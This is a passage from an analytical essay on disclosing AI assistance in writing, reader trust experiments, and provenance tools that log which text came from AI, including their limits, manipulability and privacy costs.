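Suppose the student writing about self-checkout machines gave a model the notes "self-checkout, lonely old people, low prices not worth it", and it returned two sentences. The student could disclose this with "I used AI", but that would also be true if the model had only corrected spelling. "I used ChatGPT to improve my writing" gives the tool and a purpose, but a teacher would probably picture the student's own sentences with better grammar. "ChatGPT wrote this paragraph from my notes, and I checked it" is only slightly longer, and it is much more useful because the teacher would know where the sentences came from.

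Xexéo proposes a more systematic scheme. He argues that no single scale can describe AI use, because a writer might keep a complete log of a text but hardly check it, or might closely control a long conversation without writing any of the final words. The core version has three facets, Form, Generation and Evaluation, and an extended version adds Intent, Control and Traceability. A writer can apply them to a whole document or a single paragraph. The student might fill them in like this, in plain words.

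| Facet | The student's entry for the self-checkout paragraph |
|---|---|
| Form | AI turned my notes into full sentences |
| Generation | One request and one answer; AI supplied the comparison between a chat and a discount |
| Evaluation | I compared it with my notes and saw that "not worth it" had become "may matter more" |
| Intent | To save time on the wording |
| Control | I chose the argument, and AI chose the order and emphasis |
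| Traceability | I have kept my notes and the chat |

The Evaluation entry is the most valuable, because the student has to notice that the model softened the claim to fill it in honestly. But six entries for each of 20 paragraphs makes 120, and few students would complete them all with care. Xexéo's position paper uses its own production as the worked example, so it does not show that other writers would use the scheme accurately. A less demanding version would require all six entries only where AI supplied content, and one sentence everywhere else.

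Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a shorter template for researchers, which lists the tasks their survey respondents thought most needed disclosure. Authors state whether they used AI for each task, explain how they checked its output and confirm that they take responsibility. The template would make vague statements harder to write, although a ready-made paragraph is also easier to copy without thinking.

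### How often writers disclose

Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures of AI use in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, and in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Those rates are fairly high for rules that hardly anyone enforces, but nobody knows how many of the other papers involved AI. In a 2024 survey of 816 researchers, 81% had used language models somewhere in their work. If the same share of EMNLP papers involved AI, about half of the papers that did so disclosed it. This is only a rough estimate, because the survey counted people rather than papers.

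Researchers mostly disclose the uses of AI that readers mind least. Of the ICLR disclosures, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper, which the survey respondents thought rarely needed to be disclosed, and 2.1% mentioned generating artificial data, which the respondents thought usually should be. This pattern would be expected if researchers were hiding the more serious uses, but it doesn't prove that they are, because editing is surely much more common.

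Disclosure statements are often of little use. While 71% of survey respondents wanted authors to take responsibility for the AI's work, only 23% of ICLR disclosures and 2% of EMNLP disclosures did so. One disclosure, which accepted full responsibility and stressed that AI had played no part in the ideas, appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. The papers did not share authors, and a detector classified the statement as AI-generated. At least some of those authors probably never considered whether it was true of their paper.

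There are no comparable counts for students. Fang and colleagues describe research in which students changed the tone and style of AI text before putting it in their assignments so that teachers would not notice. Others may say nothing because nobody asked, or because they consider their AI use too ordinary to mention. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers that found similar reasons for not disclosing AI use.

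### How readers respond

According to Fang and colleagues, more than 90% of about 6,000 news readers in one survey hoped journalists would disclose AI use. But when writers do disclose it, readers often trust them less.

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In all 13, with more than 5,000 participants in total, people who disclosed AI use earned less trust than people who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust fell by 16% when a professor disclosed using AI for grading. Investors' trust in firms whose advertisements disclosed AI use was 18% lower, and clients' trust in graphic designers who disclosed it was 20% lower. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed it, did not eliminate the loss of trust. Whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory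 made no difference. Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a loss of legitimacy. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), they write that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work looks less legitimate when its author draws attention to AI.

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, tested whether the amount of AI use affects how readers see an author. They had 261 people in Japan read texts such as apology letters, diary entries and encyclopedia articles, and rate the supposed author. They then highlighted some sentences, told participants what percentage of the text AI had supposedly generated or edited, and asked them to rate the author again. GPT-4o had actually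 written all the texts, so only the stated percentage varied.

The more of a text AI was said to have supplied, the less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable readers rated the writer. Ratings fell most for letters to friends and other personal messages. On a trust scale from −18 to +18, they fell about 2 points more for these messages than for descriptive texts such as news reports. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology after learning that AI had supplied just 10% of it. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

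Participants' comments suggest that some of the reaction was unfair. In 132 comments, readers complained that the writing was mechanical or unnatural, although the text was the same in both ratings. But in 183 comments, the most common type, readers said that the writer had used AI appropriately, and most of these readers believed that AI had produced less than half of the text. Some readers thought better of an author after hearing that the text contained no AI.

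### Why one experiment found the opposite

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) concluded that disclosure raises trust. They gave 69 people with a background in machine learning the abstracts of research papers from before ChatGPT. Each abstract had three versions: the researchers' original, an AI rewrite, and one AI wrote from the full paper. They told some participants which version they were reading and asked the others to guess. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

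| Version of the abstract | Readers guessing | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' original | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Rewritten by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Readers who had to guess who wrote the abstracts got 35 of 98 right, about what chance would give, and suspected AI in 18 of the 32 that people had written alone. Their comments focused on clues to authorship, such as odd phrasing, while readers who had been told wrote more about whether the abstract gave enough evidence. Disclosure apparently removed readers' suspicion and let them judge the work.

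Akpinar and colleagues say this was true even of the fully AI-written abstracts, but trust in those hardly changed. Their conclusion relies on the second column being reliably above zero when the first was not, which is weaker evidence than a difference between the two columns. With so few participants, the safest conclusion is that disclosure may have helped the abstracts in which people had done most of the work.

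The results conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of disclosure depends on what readers would otherwise believe. Akpinar and colleagues asked the guessers to think about AI, so they compared disclosure with suspicion. Clients who hear nothing about AI probably assume that their graphic designer did the work, so disclosure is bad news for them. Nakano and colleagues asked for ratings before they mentioned AI, so their experiment is closer to a writer being found out than to one being open from the start.

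People were also judging different kinds of writing. An abstract summarizes research already done, and machine learning researchers who all use language models themselves are unlikely to think less of a colleague for polishing one with AI. An apology, however, is supposed to come from the person who sends it.

Schilke and Reimann found the penalty even when people already knew that AI was involved, so differences in belief can't fully explain it. This suggests that people dislike AI use itself, or being reminded of it. The form of the disclosure may also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and found that only some disclosures reduced trust. Around two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version, and most of the others wanted a short label they could expand.

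A loss of trust is not always a reason to avoid disclosure. If a client trusted a designer because she believed he drew everything by hand, her trust was partly a mistake, and disclosure corrected it. Writers can also gain unearned trust by not disclosing AI text, so some of the loss may only remove that gain. The penalty for admitting to using AI for proofreading is harder to defend, because writers lose trust for telling readers about something that should barely matter to them.

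### When disclosure pays

Suppose a writer loses 1 unit of trust by disclosing AI use and 2 units by being exposed. These numbers are invented, but the experiments support the assumption that exposure loses more trust than disclosure. If the chance of exposure is *p*, a writer who says nothing can expect to lose 2*p*. A selfish writer therefore does better by disclosing only if 2*p* is greater than 1, which means exposure is more likely than not.

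In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026), 214 people read posts without being told that AI had altered some of them. The alterations had no detectable effect on trust. When the researchers later asked which posts AI had changed, readers were right 49% of the time. When unsure, they mostly assumed that a person had written the post.

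Silence can have its own cost or benefit even if nobody finds out. Let *D* be the cost of disclosure, *E* the cost of exposure and *S* the cost of staying silent without exposure. Disclosure then pays if

$$p>\frac{D-S}{E-S}$$

| Situation | *D* | *E* | *S* | Disclosure pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Readers mind AI use half as much | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
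| A teacher promises not to penalise permitted use | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 10% |
| An employer punishes concealment | 1 | 5 | 0 | 20% |
| Readers suspect anyone who says nothing | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 38% |
| Undisclosed AI text earns extra trust | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 60% |

Schilke and Reimann think that the penalty for disclosure would be smaller in a workplace where AI use is normal. It might be, but if the penalty for concealment shrinks equally, writers have no more reason to disclose than before. They have more reason when they lose little by disclosing a permitted use and a lot by concealing it. The teacher's promise creates that difference without the teacher having to catch anyone. But students have to believe the promise, and if the teacher marks disclosed work down, even unconsciously, they will soon learn not to disclose.

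Some people disclose AI use because they think they should be honest, and others because the form asks them to. If self-interest were the only motive, far fewer ICLR authors would have disclosed anything. But the pattern in their disclosures fits self-interest fairly well, since admitting to AI editing probably does a computer scientist almost no harm.

Running detectors on everything is the most obvious way to make exposure more likely. Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure can make people comply with a mandatory policy if an organisation enforces it strictly. But detectors also flag some people who have nothing to disclose. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that an earlier disclosure can help an author whom a detector wrongly accuses of breaking the rules, because it is evidence of how much AI they actually used. A writer who used no AI can declare that too, but may have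 no other evidence.

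## Whether a visible record of AI influence makes writers more responsible

When a detector wrongly flags an essay as AI-written, the writer needs evidence of how they wrote it. A provenance record, which software makes during writing, can supply some by showing which passages came from the writer, from AI or from elsewhere, and how they changed. The people who build these tools often also hope to influence how people use AI, because they think writers who can see what it has contributed will use it more carefully and keep control of the result.

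A record of AI influence might change what writers adopt from the AI if they look at it while they work. It might also change how teachers, editors or other readers judge the text afterwards. These two uses can conflict, because a private record is most useful to the writer if it is frank, while a stranger needs one that is hard to fake.

### How the tools work

Suppose the student writing about self-checkout machines uses an editor with a built-in chatbot. The software logs and timestamps each keystroke, deletion, paste, prompt and accepted suggestion. It then labels the words she types as hers and the words she inserts from the chatbot as the AI's. Text pasted from outside the editor could be either, so each tool needs a rule for labeling it.

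The software also has to track the text as it changes. If the chatbot supplies "Supporters of self-checkout point to lower prices" and the student types "often" before "point", the editor can split the sentence into three pieces and label her word differently from the words around it. Finally, the software displays the result as marked passages, percentages or a replay of the draft being written.

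HaLLMark, which Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2023) describe in *The HaLLMark Effect*, is mainly for the writer's own use. It puts the draft beside a GPT-4 chat window and colours any text the writer pastes from the chat orange. Clicking an orange passage brings up the prompt that produced it. If the writer rewords the passage, the orange disappears. The writer can then manually mark it green to show that AI influenced it. HaLLMark doesn't do this automatically because the researchers found automatic methods too unreliable.

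*DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of marks for readers that look like traces of work on paper. Masking tape covers text that AI wrote, smudges cover text that AI reworded, and glue remains where the writer removed an AI passage. In one of the paper's invented examples, a pupil deletes an AI-written outline but keeps its structure. Hardly any AI sentences remain in her essay, but her teacher can click on the glue to see the outline.

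Grammarly Authorship is a commercial product that works inside several writing applications. It separates typed, pasted and AI-assisted text and offers a replay, according to Xiao.

Humanly gives more control to whoever sets the task. *HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor that lets a teacher switch the built-in AI off, limit it to polishing or chat, or allow everything. The editor logs 27 kinds of activity and can issue a certificate with statistics and a replay. A digital signature lets anyone check whether the signed parts of the certificate have changed.

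In Reactant, the system that Xiao built, a writer puts a short instruction, such as "shorten", next to a passage, and an AI agent carries it out. Reactant saves the instruction with the text before and after the change. The agent also has to list which words it added, deleted or transformed, and the software checks that this list accounts for the difference between the two versions. If the agent corrects "recieved" to "received", the record links the new spelling to the old one and to the proofreading request. A co-author who finds an odd sentence can look up which request produced it. The check cannot establish that the agent understood the request or that the new sentence is true.

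| Tool | How it traces AI's part | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaLLMark | Links pasted AI text to its prompt | Coloured passages, a timeline and percentages | AI text that the writer has reworded and not marked |
| DraftMarks | Matches text to keystrokes and treats outside pastes as AI | Marks on the text, with prompts and discarded passages underneath | That a pasted passage was the writer's own |
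| Grammarly Authorship | Separates typed, pasted and AI-assisted text | A report and a replay | Who composed the words somebody typed |
| Humanly | Logs activity and AI help in its own editor | A signed certificate, a log and a replay | Anything outside the editor |
| Reactant | Saves each request with the text before and after | The requests behind each change | Whether the writer typed or pasted the text added between requests |

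### Why a percentage misleads

The simplest way to summarise a provenance record is to state what share of the words came from AI. Some publishers set a limit on that share. Hoque and colleagues cite an Authors Guild guideline that AI-generated text should make up no more than 5% of a work, and note that the guideline includes no method for measuring the percentage.

A percentage can give the wrong impression in either direction. The writer in these examples always submits 500 words.

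| What the writer does | Score from counting words | What the score hides |
|---|---|---|
| Has AI expand her bullet points, then changes 50 words | 10% human | The ideas are hers |
| Writes the text, then accepts an AI edit of 20 words | 4% AI | The edit may have reversed her conclusion |
| Reads a generated essay on her phone and types it out | 100% human | Neither the ideas nor the words are hers |
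| Pastes in a draft she wrote in another program, using DraftMarks' rule | 100% AI | Everything is hers |

The second row is the most worrying, because a score of 4% suggests there is hardly anything to check. The Claude Haiku edit that reversed a student's comparison of the benefits and drawbacks of self-driving cars did so within one sentence. Thresholds based on size can also miss small edits that change the meaning. When a writer trims AI text, DraftMarks saves a new version only if at least ten characters are removed, so deleting just the seven-letter word "perhaps" would not create one.

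Proportions also don't show how writers experience the work. *PeerPen* (2026) describes an AI tool for people who write supportive replies to others online about mental health. One participant called the work an even split with the AI, and felt most secure about ownership when they wrote first and had the AI strengthen the text. Two others felt they had only cleaned up the AI's text. The study suggests that the order of the contributions matters more than their size, though this conclusion rests on a few interviews.

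More sophisticated measures try to count information instead of words. Xie and colleagues proposed a score based on how much a person's prompt helps a language model to predict the finished text. Let *I*(*y*) be the model's total surprise at text *y*, which is high if the words are hard to predict, and let *I*(*y* | *x*) be its surprise once it has the prompt *x*. The human contribution is then

$$\phi = 1-\frac{I(y\mid x)}{I(y)}$$

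If the prompt reduces the text's unpredictability for the model from 100 units to 40, the text counts as 60% human. This seems sensible, because a detailed draft makes the final text easier to predict than a title alone does. The score also matched 96% of people's judgements when they compared pairs of texts.

However, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) show in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* that the score is easy to manipulate. They gave models only the title of a news article and eight random codes, such as PX-7A9-A11, to copy into the text. Each code raises the human score a lot because the prompt makes an otherwise unguessable string almost certain to appear. A title plus meaningless codes scored higher than a prompt that supplied the article's key ideas. For one model, the same articles averaged 85% human when the calculation used the full prompt and 15% when it left out the codes.

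A news article full of random codes would look strange, and subtler tricks, such as requesting rare words, had little or no effect in small trials. But names, quotations and technical terms are also hard to guess and easy to copy, so a writer who supplies a list of names would tend to score higher than one who supplies a simple, original argument.

Amin and colleagues did not test word counts, but they also point out that a transcript does not show who wrote the prompt, which limits any measure based only on transcripts. Suppose one student works out a detailed argument and asks AI to polish it, while another gets the same argument from a different chatbot and pastes it in with the same request. The first might deserve a score of 80% and the second 0%, but their transcripts would be identical and so would receive the same score. That score would be wrong by at least 40 points for one of them.

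### The argument from visibility to responsibility

The case for showing writers what AI has contributed goes roughly like this:

1. A visible record lets writers see how AI has influenced their text.
2. Writers who see the influence judge whether to accept it.
3. Writers who have judged it can answer for it.
4. So a visible record makes writers more responsible.

Signing a document already creates a duty to answer for it. A visible record of AI influence might make writers more careful and better able to explain what they have signed.

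### Do writers see the influence?

Writers do need some kind of record, because they have poor memories of where their ideas and wording came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic in the oceans, then write a sentence about each. For half of the ideas and half of the sentences, participants had to use text from a chatbot. About a week later, the researchers showed participants the sentences and asked where each idea and its wording had come from.

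| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When AI had supplied the idea and people had written the sentence themselves, they mistook the idea for their own more than half the time. Yet their average confidence was 80 out of 100. People also often credited AI with their own idea when AI had written the sentence.

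The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for longer work. Participants switched between working alone and using AI in a session of just over an hour, and few people would care much about their fifth idea for reducing plastic waste. But journals and courts sometimes ask for declarations months after the writing, rather than after a week as in the experiment, so an honest writer who relies on memory could easily sign a false declaration.

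Provenance tools are weakest in the same case. When a writer gets an idea from a chatbot and puts it in their own words, the software records only typing. HaLLMark depends on the writer to mark the passage green, though they can do so while they still remember where the idea came from. A saved chat preserves the evidence, but someone has to read it and notice the resemblance.

Marking AI text also doesn't guarantee that people understand what AI did. Siddiqui and colleagues gave 70 people a 600-word essay written with ChatGPT. Half read it in DraftMarks, and half read it with the AI sentences highlighted and the chat log alongside. On seven questions about the essay and how it was written, the DraftMarks group averaged 4.29 correct answers and the other group 2.86. On one question, 51.4% of the DraftMarks group were right, compared with 2.9% of the others.

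But the readers with highlighting and a chat log felt almost as well informed. They rated the information they had about the writing process at 5.24 out of 7, against 5.74 in the DraftMarks group. Seeing the AI text seems to have given them a false sense of understanding. Someone who took part in the chat should understand it better than these readers did. Siddiqui and colleagues think their marks could also help writers reflect, but leave that to future research.

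Even perfect labels would show only where words came from. A sentence marked orange could be a harmless rewording or an exaggeration of the writer's view, and the colours cannot show what the writer would have argued if the AI had not suggested a different argument.

### Do they judge it?

The best evidence that visibility changes behaviour comes from HaLLMark. Hoque and colleagues asked 13 experienced creative writers to spend 20 minutes on each of two stories, one in HaLLMark and one in an ordinary editor with a chat window. Text taken word for word from GPT-4 made up 13.66% of the stories in the ordinary editor and 3.48% in HaLLMark. One writer said that watching HaLLMark's highlights and pie chart "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine".

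Writers sent about as many prompts in both versions, so they kept consulting GPT-4 but either copied less of its wording or reworded more of it. Because reworded text loses its orange marking, a writer could lower the percentage by swapping a few words without thinking about the idea. The writers marked a further 2.99% of their HaLLMark stories as AI-influenced, but even including this, the total is less than half of what they copied in the ordinary editor. So the effect looks real, although the study was tiny and its authors designed the tool. They also asked the writers to read the US Copyright Office's policy on AI beforehand, which gave the writers a reason to limit the orange text.

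*Plotania* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing tool of the same name with virtual readers. It reports that labelling AI's contributions made people more aware of them, but also triggered anxiety about their identity as writers and led them to use AI less. Using less AI does not necessarily mean they exercised better judgement. Some may have deleted good sentences because the colour marking them as AI text was embarrassing, without considering their quality.

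Some tools distinguish AI text from the writer's own only until the writer accepts it. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), writers had to click a button to get a suggestion, which appeared in grey and turned black like the rest of the draft if they accepted it. Writers took 28% to 31% of their final text from the AI, and made fewer edits than when they wrote unaided. This shows that people may adopt a good deal of AI text even when they have to request and accept each piece. Because all the suggestions appeared in grey, the study cannot show whether the colour made writers more selective.

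Biased autocomplete shifted people's opinions even though they could see each suggestion before accepting it, and warnings did not prevent this. A label may do better than a general warning because it points to a particular sentence, but the writer still has to work out what is wrong with that sentence. For an edit, showing the old wording beside the new would probably help more, because the writer could then see, for example, that a "perhaps" had been deleted. Reactant keeps both versions, but the main evidence for it so far is the revision history of Xiao's own paper and four months of use by three colleagues. This evidence shows that people can work with the system, but it doesn't show that they catch more mistakes.

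### Can they answer for it?

Most of these studies measured writers' feelings, especially whether the text felt like their own. None had the writers defend what they wrote.

The 13 writers in the HaLLMark study rated how comfortable they would be publishing each story under their own name. The average was 4.92 out of 7 with HaLLMark and 3.39 without it. But someone can be comfortable publishing a story and still be unable to explain a paragraph in it. The study included no engineers, who need to be able to explain what they write even if novelists may not.

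Zhang and colleagues measured 176 people's sense of ownership by asking how responsible and how personally connected they felt. Each person wrote an email unaided, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach called Emma. Compared with the email, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter on a 7-point scale. Some of this difference may come from the tasks rather than the AI, since people could feel less attached to a product proposal than to an email.

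If AI supplied nearly a third of the words, it seems fair for writers to feel that the text is somewhat less theirs. A good record should therefore sometimes lower a writer's sense of ownership, though the paper treats the drop as a problem for designers to solve.

Writers can also feel more ownership of a text when less of it is their own. In the same study, suggestions that imitated the writer's style raised ownership by 0.43 points, even though those writers included about five percentage points more AI text. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) found that ownership was lower when an AI drew on passages that people had highlighted while reading. They relied on it more, but their average ownership rating was 3.72, compared with 4.80 without this personalisation. The results may differ because imitating someone's style and using their highlights are different kinds of help.

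The argument would be fairly easy to test properly. Writers could ask AI to edit their drafts, and researchers could then plant a few changes of meaning in the edited versions and give half of the writers a provenance display. The researchers could count how many planted changes each group caught, and question the writers about the text a week later. If the display improved only how writers felt, both groups would do equally badly.

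For some documents, even a perfect record of where the words came from would not help much. Writers take responsibility for facts by checking them, and a tool that records who supplied each sentence does not necessarily record who checked it. For example, a log might show that a lawyer accepted a citation from ChatGPT but not whether anyone then opened the case, which matters more to the court.

### Drafts and logs as evidence for other people

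A timestamped log is harder to reconstruct afterwards than a set of notes and drafts. It can show an essay developing over two weeks, with false starts and rearranged sentences, or 900 words pasted in at once.

The log is evidence of how the text reached the editor, not of what the student understands. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a Humanly certificate cannot rule out outside help, because a writer can type out AI text from another device or dictate it. The digital signature protects the certificate from later changes but cannot correct a misleading log.

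AI agents can also do the typing, so Humanly analyses typing rhythm and editing behaviour to detect them. In a test on 20 sessions by an OpenAI agent and 17 by people, it caught 85% of the agent's sessions and wrongly flagged none of the human ones. This is promising, but a detector that wrongly flagged 10% of human sessions would still have about a one-in-six chance of flagging none out of 17. It also can't catch a student who retypes AI text from a phone, because a human is typing.

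A draft history is stronger evidence that a student wrote the work than a missing one is that they cheated. Faking two weeks of plausible revisions takes effort, while an honest student produces them in the course of writing. But many honest students write by hand, use programs that keep no history, or start a new file for each version. A university that wants to rely on draft histories should tell students before they start writing, and should not treat a missing history as proof of cheating.

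Logs are also useful when nobody suspects misconduct. Siddiqui and colleagues showed DraftMarks to seven teachers, seven academic reviewers and seven general readers. The teachers liked being able to see what a pupil was struggling with. A teacher who sees repeated requests for help with paragraph transitions, for example, knows what to teach next. A teacher could also use the log to choose questions for a short conversation with the pupil, which tests understanding better than the log does.

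The teachers, who all came from private schools with classes of about 20, said that analysing logs in such detail needs manageable class sizes. For a lecturer with 300 essays, five minutes on each log would add 25 hours of work. The reviewers were less interested, and one said that "this seems like extra work". They cared whether AI had supplied a paper's ideas, and the source of an idea is harder to log than the source of its wording.

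There is little evidence that certificates help outsiders judge better. Zhu and colleagues showed 30 people screenshots of Humanly certificates, and the participants rated the certificates' fairness and trustworthiness at 4.36 out of 5. Nobody tested whether these people correctly judged how a text was written. Since readers with chat logs were falsely confident, the high rating is not very reassuring.

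### Objections to recording writers

The most obvious objection to keeping such records is that it is surveillance. Humanly can log each time a writer leaves the page, but not whether they left to use another chatbot, check a dictionary or attend to a child. Prompts are more revealing, because people tell chatbots things they would never put in the document. A lawyer's prompts may contain a client's secrets, and a student's may mention an illness. Hoque and colleagues worry that publishers might use the tool they designed for writers to police those writers.

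Zhu and colleagues say that writers should know what the software records, who can see it and how long it is kept. This information is a minimum, but it gives little choice to a student whose course requires the software. Writers in their study rated Humanly 3.73 out of 5 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety, less favourably than the other groups did. Some were uneasy about such detailed recording.

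Writers may also censor themselves. Some HaLLMark participants thought that the display could make people nervous about overusing AI. One feared that readers would nitpick, and another did not want readers to reduce a story to a single number. They have reason to worry, since readers often trust writers less after learning that they used AI. The harm could be greater in a classroom, where a student who knows that the teacher will read every prompt may stop asking basic questions, which are often the most helpful.

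*Human-AI Interaction Traces as Blackout Poetry* (2026) suggests presenting AI text as raw material and showing readers what the writer selected and shaped, because records designed for auditing invite undue scrutiny. The paper compares this to blackout poetry, in which a poet covers most of the words on a printed page so that the remaining ones form a poem. This kind of record could suit a novelist who wants to explain her methods, but an examiner would learn less from it because the writer decides what to display.

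Records can be unfair to people who write in unusual ways. Humanly's warning signs include text that accumulates rapidly and text from an untracked source, and a disabled student using dictation software could trigger both. DraftMarks treats text it cannot match to keystrokes as AI-generated, so it might label everything that student dictated as AI. A detector based on typing rhythm could misjudge someone who types with a switch or an eye tracker, and a test on 17 people can hardly rule this out. A slow writer may also not want a teacher to see that one paragraph took three hours.

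Some of these problems can be fixed. Software could let writers register dictation or other aids as their own input, and institutions could accept handwritten notes or a conversation instead of a log. Staff should treat an unusual pattern as a reason to ask a question, never as proof of misconduct. But the system would still burden disabled students more than others if only they had to explain their logs.

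Giving writers control of their records addresses several of these objections. HaLLMark lets writers edit their history, and DraftMarks asks for permission before it starts tracking. But a writer who can edit a record can remove the embarrassing parts, which makes it weaker evidence for anyone else. As a compromise, the writer could keep a signed log privately and release only the part relevant to a dispute. Writers would have little control if officials treated every refusal to release more as an admission, so the university would have to accept that the rest stays private.

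Recording less would also help. For many disputes, it would be enough to keep the last version before AI changed the text, the writer's requests to the AI, and the version the writer approved, without recording details such as typing speed. If the student who doubted that America was ready for self-driving cars had asked for the grammar edit and kept these three records, anyone could see that the request mentioned only grammar and that the edit reversed the comparison.
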